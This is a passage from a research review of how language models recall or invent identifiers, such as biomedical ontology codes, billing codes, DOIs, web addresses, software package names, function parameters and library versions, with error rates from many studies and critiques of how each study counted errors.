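| HGNC gene number | 1.0 | 8.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gene symbol | 9,309 | 98.7% | 19.5% | 8.2% | 4.3% |

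The last two rows are the best test of the idea that models learn an identifier's format but not its content. GPT-4o's accuracy drops from 98.7% to 8.5% when only the kind of code changes. The genes and their names stay the same, so unfamiliarity with the genes can't explain the drop.

The remaining difference between gene symbols and gene numbers is how often they appear in text. PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, contains the average gene symbol thousands of times and the average gene number about once. GPT-4o might get the symbols right simply because they appeared so often in its training data.

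The fine-tuning results help with this, though less than Pericharla and colleagues suggest. After training on arbitrary codes, Llama gave many of the codes in its training set correctly but almost none of the others, as expected if the codes follow no pattern. Accuracy on unseen pairs improved noticeably only for gene symbols. But the researchers' measure of generalisation counts only the answers that became right. Subtracting those that became wrong leaves a net gain of 3.9 percentage points from name to symbol and 21 points from symbol to name.

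Llama may also have learned many of the unseen symbols in pretraining, and learned from fine-tuning only what sort of answer to give. The 2025 version favours this explanation. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models must memorise arbitrary codes one by one than that they derive symbols from names.

Models did even worse when given a code and asked for the name. GPT-4o almost never identified a symptom from its HPO code or a gene from its HGNC number. Pericharla and colleagues attribute this to word order, since articles usually print the name before the code. Asking a model what a code stands for is therefore a poor way to check the code.

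### How often a code appears in print

Models recall some arbitrary codes, and how often people use a code best predicts whether a model will recall it. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the codes of 18,988 Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) terms and 4,023 Gene Ontology (GO) terms for parts of the cell. They then used nine properties of each term to predict whether the models would answer correctly.

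The strongest predictors measured exposure to the code, such as how many articles print it and how often curators have used the term to annotate a disease or protein. The length of the name and its position in the database's hierarchy mattered little. About 40% of the HPO terms and 54% of the GO terms had no annotations. For these terms, the models gave the right code 0.3% of the time in HPO and 0.4% in GO.

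Unused codes also explain why the two studies seem to conflict. GPT-4o got 17.8% of GO codes right in the study by Hier and colleagues, but 35.6% in the 2025 study by Pericharla and colleagues. Hier and colleagues included every term for a part of the cell, while the other study included only 1,839 of them. Almost exactly that many have at least one annotation, so the smaller set probably left out the unused terms, on which models nearly always fail.

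Excluding the unused terms from Hier and colleagues' test raises GPT-4o's accuracy on GO to about 39%. The 2026 study, which also excluded unused codes and balanced its sample by frequency, found 33.3%. For HPO, both 2025 studies covered nearly the whole list and found 8.8%.

How often a term's name appears is a much weaker guide to a model's accuracy than how often its code appears. Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024), in *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, tested GPT-4, now an old model, on three kinds of arbitrary code. Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.33 with the code's frequency in PubMed Central, but only 0.03 to 0.14 with the name's frequency. The average HPO name appeared 22,255 times in the archive and its code once, so a model can have read about a symptom thousands of times without learning its code.

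The protein database UniProt assigns proteins arbitrary codes called accession numbers. GPT-4 gave the right accession number for 46% of about 4,000 well-studied proteins and the right gene symbol for 95%. Its accuracy on symbols didn't depend on how often they appeared, and stayed above 80% even for the rarest. This supports the idea that a symbol's resemblance to the name helps in its own right. But even the rarest symbols appeared more than 100 times, so none was as rare as a typical HPO code.

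Hier and colleagues also found that models did better on HPO codes whose digits begin with 000, after allowing for the other properties. They suggest that models split these numbers into more predictable tokens. Alternatively, the low numbers may belong to older entries, which have had longer to spread across the web.

The prompt told the models to return only the code, so a chatbot free to abstain might give fewer wrong ones.

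Models can also be more accurate in use than across a whole database, because people mostly ask about common things. Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, showed 27 photographs of patients with rare diseases to GPT-4o and asked for the HPO terms and codes. It gave the wrong code in 57% of cases, compared with 91% for the whole list, perhaps because visible signs such as albinism are among the better-known entries.

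*MSeqDR PMD-VR* describes building a registry of mitochondrial disease cases, using language models to turn free-text symptoms into HPO terms. The models often chose the correct term but sometimes attached the wrong code to it, so the researchers added human review to catch such errors.

### Invented codes and real codes on the wrong term

A wrong code may be a fabrication or a substitution. Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, counted the two separately. They tested four models, now obsolete, on GO, the anatomy database Uberon, the disease classification ICD-10 and Wikidata, a general database of people, places and things. The table shows how GPT-4's answers divide up:

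| Database | Right code | Real code for something else | Code that does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 13% | 81% | 7% |
| Uberon | 1% | 83% | 16% |
| ICD-10 | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| Wikidata | 1% | 84% | 15% |

Substitutions outnumbered fabrications in all four databases, but this doesn't always mean the model recalled a real code. Wikidata has about 100 million entries, numbered mostly in sequence, so a number the model makes up will often belong to a real entry.

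Luck explains the GO results much less well, because GO uses only about 43,000 of the ten million possible seven-digit numbers. Even allowing for the way GO's numbers cluster, a model picking numbers at random would hit a real code far less often than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 also gave only 12,308 different codes for 42,854 terms, so it was reusing codes it had learned. The wrong code often belonged to a term with a similar name. On average, about a third of the different words in the two names appeared in both.

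Bombieri and colleagues also counted the web pages that contain both a term and its code, then sorted the terms into 50 groups by that count. GPT-4 was generally more accurate on groups with higher counts, with a rank correlation of 0.98 for GO and 0.92 for ICD-10. These correlations are between group averages and would be lower for individual terms.

### Newer models on hospital notes

More recent models still invent codes. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hospital discharge summaries. The models had to supply codes from SNOMED CT, a very large vocabulary of clinical terms. In one version of the test, the researchers marked the phrases and asked only for the codes:

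| Model | Right code | Real code for something else | Not in the US edition of SNOMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 42% | 19% |

The figures in the middle column are probably too high. The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells medical language software, and many of the reference answers came from a commercial engine of this kind. A model would be marked wrong for choosing a slightly broader or narrower term than the engine did. The last column doesn't have this problem because it depends only on whether a code is in the edition.

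Born and colleagues emphasise a higher range, 20–55%, which is the share of distinct codes that do not exist. In the tests where the models had no list to choose from, 11–19% of all the codes they gave, counting repeats, were missing from the edition. The first range is higher because a real code can recur many times in the notes, while most of the invented ones appeared only a few times.

Nearly all the non-existent codes were also malformed. The last digit of a SNOMED code is a check digit, calculated from the other digits so that software can catch typing errors. In most versions of the test, more than 99% of the malformed codes had the wrong check digit, so the models evidently didn't apply the formula. A short program that checks this digit would catch almost all of the invented codes but none of the substitutions.

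Some codes that failed the existence check were real but belonged to another vocabulary. GPT-5.2 often answered with codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests. For MCV, a measure of red blood cell size, it once gave 787-2, the correct LOINC code. About another 4–5% of the different codes were in SNOMED but no longer active. These are like stale answers, since the codes were once valid.

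Born and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept was and how often models invented its code. They measured how often each concept came up in 100,000 discharge summaries, not how often its code appeared in print, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier studies. Their measure is closer to the frequency of the name, which Do and colleagues had also found to be a poor predictor. The phrases that drew the most invented codes included abbreviations for routine blood tests, such as MCV and WBC (white blood cell count). Doctors write these constantly but rarely put a SNOMED code beside them.

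They also counted only invented codes. If a model usually answers a question about a rare concept with a real code for something else, rarity can lower its accuracy without raising its invention rate.

In another version of the test, a search program found the five SNOMED terms closest to each phrase, and the model picked one. GPT-5.2 then invented no codes, and the two Claude models invented one each. However, at most about a fifth of the codes were right, and nearly all the wrong ones were real codes that didn't match the phrase.

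Models choose codes from search results more accurately when the results are good and the task is simpler. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, 33 models matched 437 short clinical phrases in Portuguese to primary-care codes, using results from a search engine. Of the 33, 28 scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines the share of chosen codes that are right with the share of right codes that the model finds.

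### Billing codes

American hospitals bill with a version of ICD-10 whose codes are partly systematic. In M25.562, the letter M covers diseases of muscles, bones and joints, M25 is a group of joint disorders, and the remaining digits narrow this to pain in the left knee. A model can therefore learn how a code starts without learning how it ends.

In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025), most near misses came at the last or second-to-last level of the code hierarchy, so the model chose a real code close to the right one. In one case, it gave the code for an abnormal blood lead level instead of the one for an unspecified abnormality in blood chemistry. But a model can also make such errors by misreading the patient's record, even if it remembers the codes correctly.

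The same uncertainty affects *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding*. OpenAI's o3, which reasons step by step before answering, gave the right ICD-9 code for the main diagnosis of 136 out of 300 patients. Llama 3.1, which does not reason this way, was right for 128. The small difference fits the expectation that reasoning helps little with recalling an arbitrary code, but some of the errors were probably wrong diagnoses.

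Models can memorise a complete set of codes if developers train them on it. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* reports that fine-tuning on 74,260 pairs of ICD-10 codes and descriptions raised the share of exact matches from under 1% to 97%. After further training on varied wording, the share of exact matches on real clinical notes was 69%. Pericharla and colleagues found almost no benefit for arbitrary codes left out of training, so a model trained this way would probably need retraining whenever the official list changes.

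### DOIs and PubMed numbers

Evidence on the identifiers of papers is older and mostly comes from tests of whole citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* summarises several tests from 2023 and 2024. In one, a chatbot's DOIs failed for 29% of natural-science citations. The summary gives two conflicting failure rates for the humanities, 62% and 89%. In another test, only 16–20% of references to real papers had the right DOI.

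In an early test by Alkaissi and McFarlane, also in that summary, ChatGPT produced five references to medical papers that did not exist. Each came with a PubMed number, the code that the US National Library of Medicine gives to articles in its index, but the numbers belonged to unrelated papers. When the researchers asked again, ChatGPT repeated the invented titles with different numbers, which were also wrong.

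PubMed assigns its numbers in sequence, so almost any number in the right range belongs to some article. An invented DOI is more likely to lead nowhere, because publishers can use long strings of letters and digits and leave most combinations unused. The same recall error can therefore look like a mix-up with another article when the identifier is a PubMed number, and like fabrication when it is a DOI.

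### Web addresses in systems that search

A model can often guess the site name and headline words in a web address, but not an article number near the end. Search should solve this by giving the model addresses to copy. Without search, models gave working addresses for only 40–70% of their medical sources, according to the same summary.

To see how often addresses fail when models can search, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* analyses answers from ten systems to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. A dead link alone doesn't prove invention, because real pages disappear. The researchers therefore used two steps:

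1. A program requested each address. It counted the address as dead if the site returned an error or did not respond, except for the error that sites commonly use to block automated visitors.
2. The program looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, the researchers called the link stale. If it had none, they called it hallucinated.

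The researchers describe their estimates as lower bounds, but the method can overcount invented addresses as well as undercount them. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that vanished before anyone saved it counts as invented. Some sites send visitors to a working page whatever address they type, so an invented address there counts as live.

The table shows six of the ten systems:

| System | Addresses | Dead | Of all addresses, stale | Of all addresses, hallucinated |
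|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Stale links are a sign that a system used search results, because a search index can list a page that has since been removed. The archive had no copy of any dead address given by GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or their two smaller versions. The researchers take this as a sign that these models wrote the addresses without relying on what they had retrieved, though they couldn't inspect the systems to confirm it.

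Deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report from the results, had the highest combined rate of hallucinated web addresses, at 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for systems with ordinary search. But nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses came from Gemini's agent, so the combined rate mainly reflects that product. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary search systems.

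The comparison between Gemini 2.5 Pro's two modes is more informative because both use the same model. The rate was nearly three times as high with deep research. The researchers suggest that an agent combining many pages may blend their addresses into new ones, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited. Both explanations are guesses, since the researchers had no access to either system's design.

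They also tested three systems, two of them newer, on questions from 32 fields. Dead links made up 4.2% of addresses for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are weak evidence about how often the models invent addresses, because the addresses came from the search tools' records of sources as well as from text the models wrote.

When the researchers let these three systems test their own links and replace the bad ones before answering, the share of dead links fell to between 0.1% and 0.8%. A further 10–20% of links gave no clear result, mostly because sites blocked the checking program. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, had the same tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work.

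## Tests of generated code: packages, function signatures and version numbers

Code is full of exact names, and a program that contains a wrong one often stops with an error, so invented names are easier to detect in code than in most prose. Most programmers use *packages*, or *libraries*, which are bundles of code that other people have written and shared. A *registry* is a public catalogue from which anyone can install a package by name. Python programmers mostly use a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use npm.

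A package contains *functions*, each of which does one job. A program *calls* a function by giving its name and values for its *parameters*, or settings. The function's *signature* lists the parameters it accepts. Developers publish packages in numbered *versions*, such as 4.2.0, and a new version may rename, move or remove functions and parameters.

Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, give an example of a call with an invented parameter:

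`CountVectorizer(stop_words='english', punctuation_pattern=r'\\W')`

CountVectorizer, a tool for counting the words in documents, has a `stop_words` parameter that makes it skip common words. It has no `punctuation_pattern` parameter, although the name follows the same style.

### Packages that do not exist

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) ran the standard early test for invented packages in *We Have a Package for You!*. They took half of their requests from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and had a model write the other half from descriptions of popular packages. Sixteen models from 2023 and 2024 produced 576,000 code samples.

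The researchers searched each sample for install commands to find out which packages it needed. They also asked the model which packages were needed, once by showing it the code and once by repeating the original request. They counted a package as invented if its name was not on the registry's January 2024 list.

Of 2.23 million package names collected from language models, 19.7% did not exist. The average share of invented names was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.6%. Models invented packages more often in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%).

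Those models are now obsolete. In April 2026, Churilov put the same requests to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. The figures below come from the paper's fourth version, of November 2026, which replaces the earlier numbers. The first three columns give the share of package mentions that referred to nonexistent packages. The fourth gives the share of answers with at least one such mention, and the last gives the share of requests for which the model supplied no usable code.

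| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both | Answers affected | No usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

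The newer models did about as well as the commercial models of 2024, so the best models showed little improvement over two years. The gap between commercial and open models has disappeared, but that finding depends on a single open model, DeepSeek V3.2. It has 671 billion parameters, while most of the open models in the earlier test had 34 billion or fewer. Churilov warns that smaller open models may still invent packages as often as before.

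The two tests also collected package names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and *import statements*, the lines of code that load packages, and did not ask the models for lists. A model may invent more packages when asked to list them than when writing code, so the two sets of rates are only roughly comparable.

Other features of the test could have lowered the rates. The requests have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them. GPT-5.4-mini ran with its reasoning set to the minimum and gave no usable code for nearly a third of the requests. Excluding those requests raises the share of its answers that contained an invented package from 2.15% to about 3.1%. Churilov did not test coding agents, which can look a package up before using it.

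Models invented more packages in both tests when requests were about newer subjects. All 16 older models did worse on questions and packages that had become popular in 2023. The 2026 models still did somewhat worse on these requests. For Stack Overflow questions, they invented 3.1% of packages when the question was newer and 2.3% when it was older. For requests written by a model, the rates were 5.4% and 4.8%. The 2026 models' training data extended well past 2023, so the knowledge cutoff can't explain the remaining difference, but less coverage of newer subjects in the training text might.

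### How counting rules change the rate

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.6–6.1%, about a quarter higher than in the new version. They relied on an old list of packages that lacked some newer ones. For the new version, Churilov checked each name against the live registries by two methods, on two consecutive days, and used the creation dates of existing packages to tell whether they already existed when the model named them.

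A larger correction concerned packages whose import name differs from their registry name. For example, programmers install the image package Pillow as `pillow` but import it as `PIL`. A program that treats every imported name as a package name will count the correct line `import PIL` as an invention. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections removed 296 of 1,394 supposed inventions, including 189 correct import names and 51 names that belonged to packages that already existed.

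The list of import names that Churilov used covers only about 1,157 packages, so some correct Python code probably still counts as wrong. JavaScript programs normally import a package under its registered name, so this error raises only the Python rates. It could explain part of the reversal since 2024, when JavaScript was worse. But it seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because roughly half to two thirds of the Python names still counted as invented would have to be correct import names.

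Counting rules probably matter even more for Rust, where packages are called "crates". In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) report that 22% of the crates named by six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, did not exist. By their own analysis, 45% of these supposed inventions were real parts of Rust's standard library, which comes with the language. They treat these as faulty references. But a Rust program can declare that it uses the library's `thread` part and then correctly write just `thread`, and the extraction rules they describe don't allow for this.

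Five of the ten most frequent inventions look like real Rust names with a stray "t" in front, such as "thashset" for HashSet, so the extraction program may have misread the code. Such errors would help explain why a model with half a billion parameters had almost the same rate of inventions as one with 32 billion (20.4% and 20.1%).

The rate also rises if researchers count distinct names instead of mentions, because models use the same few real packages over and over. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) gave newer models requests that real users had typed into a chatbot. Their answers used 403 different Python modules (units of code that a program can import), of which 47, or 12%, did not exist. Because this figure counts distinct names, it does not show that these models invented packages three times as often as Churilov's did.

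### Invented names that come back

Invented package names often recur when a request is repeated, unlike most invented references. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced an invented package and gave each to the same model ten more times. The model repeated the original name all ten times for 43% of the requests and never for 39%. So a package may not exist even if a model names it repeatedly.

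Restricting the models to their more probable tokens did not make them invent fewer packages, so the false name was often the model's best guess. Package names usually describe what the package does, so a model can partly guess them, as it can gene symbols. A given request may then lead to the same wrong guess each time. When asked directly, three of the four models the researchers examined closely could tell the packages they had invented from real ones more than 75% of the time.

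Different models sometimes invent the same name. In the 2024 test, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from just one of the 16 models. In the 2026 test, 104 names came from all five models. Those 104 are 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but they account for 42% of the times a model mentioned a package that did not exist. More than half of the 104 differ by a single character from the name of a real package.

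Churilov suggests that tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by an informal name, and that developers train different models on the same pages. Ravichander and colleagues found nonexistent package names in training text, which is consistent with this suggestion.

Recurring names are a security problem because a stranger can register one, and people who trust the model's answer may then install the stranger's code. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%. At least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the others, though most may be harmless. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had removed for containing malware. Those are closer to outdated answers than to inventions, since the packages once existed.

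### Functions and parameters in common and rare libraries

Models can also invent functions and parameters for packages that exist. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, tested whether these errors depend on how widely programmers use a function. They wrote 622 short programs for Amazon and Microsoft cloud services, stopped each one just before a function call, and had models complete it.

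To check a call, they built a dummy function with the same signature as the real one. The call was valid if the dummy accepted its parameters. They also counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a very large public collection of code. The table shows the share of valid calls:

| Model | More than 100 appearances | 11–100 | 10 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
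| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 84.4% | 37.3% | 11.6% |

These models are out of date, and current ones probably have better rates, but the pattern is still informative. The larger StarCoder2 model did only slightly better than the smaller one on common functions but got twice as many rare functions right. An invalid call is not always an invention, because the model may instead have chosen a different real function or left out a required parameter.

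Jain and colleagues then gave StarCoder2-3B part of the documentation for the correct function. With no help, 42% of its calls were valid. The function's name alone raised this only to 53%, but the name with the list of parameters raised it to 87%, so much of the difficulty was in the signature. Irrelevant documentation reduced valid calls to common functions, which fell from 84% to 67% when the researchers supplied one document that was the right one only half the time.

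A company's private code is an extreme case, because it appears in no public training data. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) describes a small test at Huawei with four older open models. The models invented 12.75% of calls to public libraries and 85.25% of calls to functions from the company's own project. With 100 calls of each kind, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

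Programs can also call a web service by sending a request to one of its *endpoints*, the addresses where it accepts requests. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that open models invented on average 31% of the endpoints in artificial tasks and 29% in a real-world set. These averages exclude models that mostly failed to produce working code.

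### Calls that were once right

Developers *deprecate* a function when they advise people to stop using it, usually because they have replaced it. The function may keep working for years before they remove it. A model that writes a deprecated call gives a stale answer rather than an invented one.

Once a library's developers have removed a function or parameter, an outdated call produces the same kind of error as an invented one, so running the code doesn't show which it is. Miranda-Pena and colleagues show a call to the plotting library Matplotlib that contains `use_line_collection`, which they describe as an imaginary parameter, although earlier versions of Matplotlib accepted it.

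Deprecated calls can be very common in generated code. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which 25–38% of the calls that models wrote for eight Python libraries were deprecated. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) puts the rate for GPT-3.5, now an old model, at 37.4%.

More recent evidence separates the two kinds of error. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, had five models write 300 programs each. The programs used LangChain, AutoGen and similar Python libraries for building AI applications, which change unusually fast. The table counts the errors in how the programs referred to libraries:

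| Error | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented library or component | 28 | 31 | 37 | 20 | 48 |
| Deprecated library or component | 49 | 69 | 62 | 102 | 91 |
| Real component, wrong location | 35 | 41 | 54 | 89 | 103 |
| Missing import | 29 | 36 | 31 | 38 | 53 |
| Unused import | 27 | 19 | 28 | 53 | 44 |

Every model used deprecated references more often than invented ones. Many of the wrong import locations were probably outdated too. For example, LangChain's developers moved its ChatOpenAI component to a separate package, but models kept importing it from its old location. Mistral invented the fewest references but used the most deprecated ones, so a single error rate would be a poor measure of how much a model invents.

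The researchers chose these libraries because they change quickly, so deprecated references are probably rarer in ordinary code. When a system gave GPT-5 current documentation and checked the results, the model's inventions fell from 28 to 11 and its deprecated references from 49 to 31.

Models can keep using outdated knowledge even when the user supplies the correct information. Ashik and colleagues collected 270 changes made to popular Python libraries after December 2023 and described each one to 11 models with earlier training cutoffs. About a quarter of the resulting programs did not use the change at all, and 43% of the rest ran. When the models also received the full documentation, 93% of the programs used the change at least in part, and 66% of those ran. The models did worst when a function stayed in place but its name, parameters or output changed.

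The researchers then used a language model to sort the failures that remained after they also told the tested models to reason and check their work. Among the 195 programs that ignored the change, 42% left out what it required and 16% used only the old function. Among the 781 that tried to use the change but did not run, 27% had wrong parameters and 16% assumed that the function did something it does not do. These shares are approximate, since the sorting agreed with a human check in 45 of 50 cases.

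### Version numbers

Some projects must use an old version of a library, so the newest form of a call is wrong for them. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 Python problems, each with a required library version. One problem requires a chart made with version 0.13.0 of the library Seaborn. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with the parameter `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

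The best models of the time, including o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 48–51% of the problems. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, within most of the models' training periods, so the main difficulty was telling several versions apart. Some failures may have been ordinary programming mistakes, which the success rates do not separate from version errors.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested version numbers in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*. They gave ten models 1,000 programming questions and asked them to write a version number beside each imported package. About 9% of GPT-5.4's versions failed a check against PyPI, as did about 14% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are approximate because the paper defines the rate in two slightly different ways. The failures also include withdrawn releases and packages missing from PyPI, so not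 all of them were invented version numbers.

How often a model gave version numbers depended strongly on the format of the answer. GPT-5.4 gave them for 95% of packages when it had to write them beside the imports, but for only 6% when the researchers asked for a separate file listing packages and versions. Such a file is valid with bare package names, so a model can leave the versions out.

Most of the version numbers were real, but many did not work with the code. Models tended to repeat a few popular releases, and one release accounted for 43% of the version numbers they gave for numpy, a package for numerical work. The versions they gave most often were typically 9 to 31 months older than the models' knowledge cutoffs. When Wang and colleagues tried to install the packages that the models had listed beside their imports, only 20–63% of the programs, depending on the model, installed and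 passed an automatic check for mismatched calls. The main cause of failure was that packages would not install, often because old releases don't work with newer versions of Python.

### What running the code catches

Python reports an error when a program imports a missing package, calls a missing function or passes an unknown parameter. The error message can help a model correct its code. When Misra and colleagues showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet the result of one failed test, its success rate on hidden tests rose from 49% to 66%. Its success rate on the test it was shown reached 76%, so some of the corrections satisfied only that test.

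Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it, so an invented name can go unnoticed for a long time in code that rarely runs. *Static analysis* tools address this by inspecting code without running it. In tests by Miranda-Pena and colleagues, these tools found 14–85% of library errors, depending on the tool, the model and the set of problems. After examining 600 cases by hand, the researchers estimated that even ideal tools could catch at most 48.5–77%.

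Generated code can produce an error message even when the model invented nothing. On two of the three sets of problems, vague instructions caused more than a third of the apparent inventions. For example, "dataset" in a request could mean either of two common data formats, and the test would use only one of them.

A program can run without errors and still be wrong. A deprecated function usually keeps working until its developers remove it, and a real function used in the wrong place may return a plausible but incorrect result. An invented package name stops causing an error once somebody registers it. When Miranda-Pena and colleagues had o3-mini repair GPT-4's failed programs on one set of data-science problems, the share of programs that ran rose from 77% to 85%, but the share that gave correct results rose only from 48% to 49%.

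## Tests on rarely covered people, places and topics

Researchers testing whether models invent more about rarely covered subjects, such as minor politicians, small towns and narrow specialties, need to know how often a model is wrong about a subject and how often that subject appeared in its training data. The second is harder to establish because the companies behind the leading models do not publish that data, so most studies use a proxy for how often a subject appeared.

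### Estimating how often a fact appeared

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, came closest to directly counting how often a fact appears in training text. They used two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, whose training text is public. They used a program to record which people, places and things each document mentioned. For the question of which city the poet Dante was born in, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence.

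A document can mention both Dante and his birthplace without saying that he was born there. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 trivia questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The counts also covered only English text, although BLOOM was trained on many languages. The researchers dropped every question with a count of zero because they assumed the program had made a mistake, so their results provide little evidence about facts that are absent from a model's training data.

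The number of documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer still predicts accuracy much better than the number that mention the subject. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. A fact can be obscure even when its subject is well known, as with an obscure detail about a famous person or the database code of a common symptom.

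When a model's training data is secret, researchers can count documents in a public collection instead. Those counts should work for ranking facts from rare to common. Kandpal and colleagues compared counts for the same trivia questions in five large collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

An easier way to estimate how much has been written about a subject is to count views of its Wikipedia page. But page views measure reading, and a new film can lead millions of people to read the page of a historical figure about whom little has been written. Recent views may also reflect interest that arose after the model's training data ended.

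Researchers can also count the links to a subject's page, or the facts about it in a database. Those counts depend on how thoroughly editors have covered the subject on one site, and miss text everywhere else. Page views and links also give a single number for each subject, so a politician's party and birthday look equally well known.

### Early results

The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around ten training documents contained both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but every model Kandpal and colleagues tested did worse on rarer facts.

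Questions about rare facts are probably not harder in themselves. The researchers looked at how well people answered another set of questions when they had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and people did best on the rarest facts.

The researchers also tested the cause directly by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then training it again from scratch without any of the relevant documents for a sample of trivia questions. This removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions that had few, because the first model already answered those badly.

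Calderon and colleagues found that the best recent models had encoded rare facts from Wikipedia nearly as often as popular ones, and that most of the remaining gap between the two was in recall. Kandpal and colleagues had earlier estimated that a model like BLOOM would need around a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts, which now looks too pessimistic.

Two other early tests used measures of popularity that were easier to obtain. PopQA, which Mallen, Asai and colleagues built in 2022, contains about 14,000 questions and ranks their subjects by Wikipedia page views. Models did much worse on less-viewed subjects, and increasing a model's size helped mainly with popular ones. For Head-to-Tail, a 2023 test, Sun, Xu and colleagues sorted subjects from most to least popular into "head", "torso" and "tail" groups, and accuracy fell from each group to the next.

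In American case law, the rank of the court is another measure of coverage. Lawyers and journalists write far more about a typical Supreme Court ruling than about a typical federal trial court ruling. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested models that are now obsolete on questions about federal cases. The models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases, more on appeals court cases and the most on trial court cases.

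### Two error rates

A model that gets fewer obscure questions right does not necessarily invent more, because it may decline to answer instead. Newer tests therefore report several numbers, including two that are easy to confuse. The first is wrong answers as a share of all questions. The second is wrong answers as a share of only the questions the model got wrong or declined to answer.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, call the second number the hallucination rate. Their benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, after an instruction to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each answer as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or abstained (a), and the researchers calculate:

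accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

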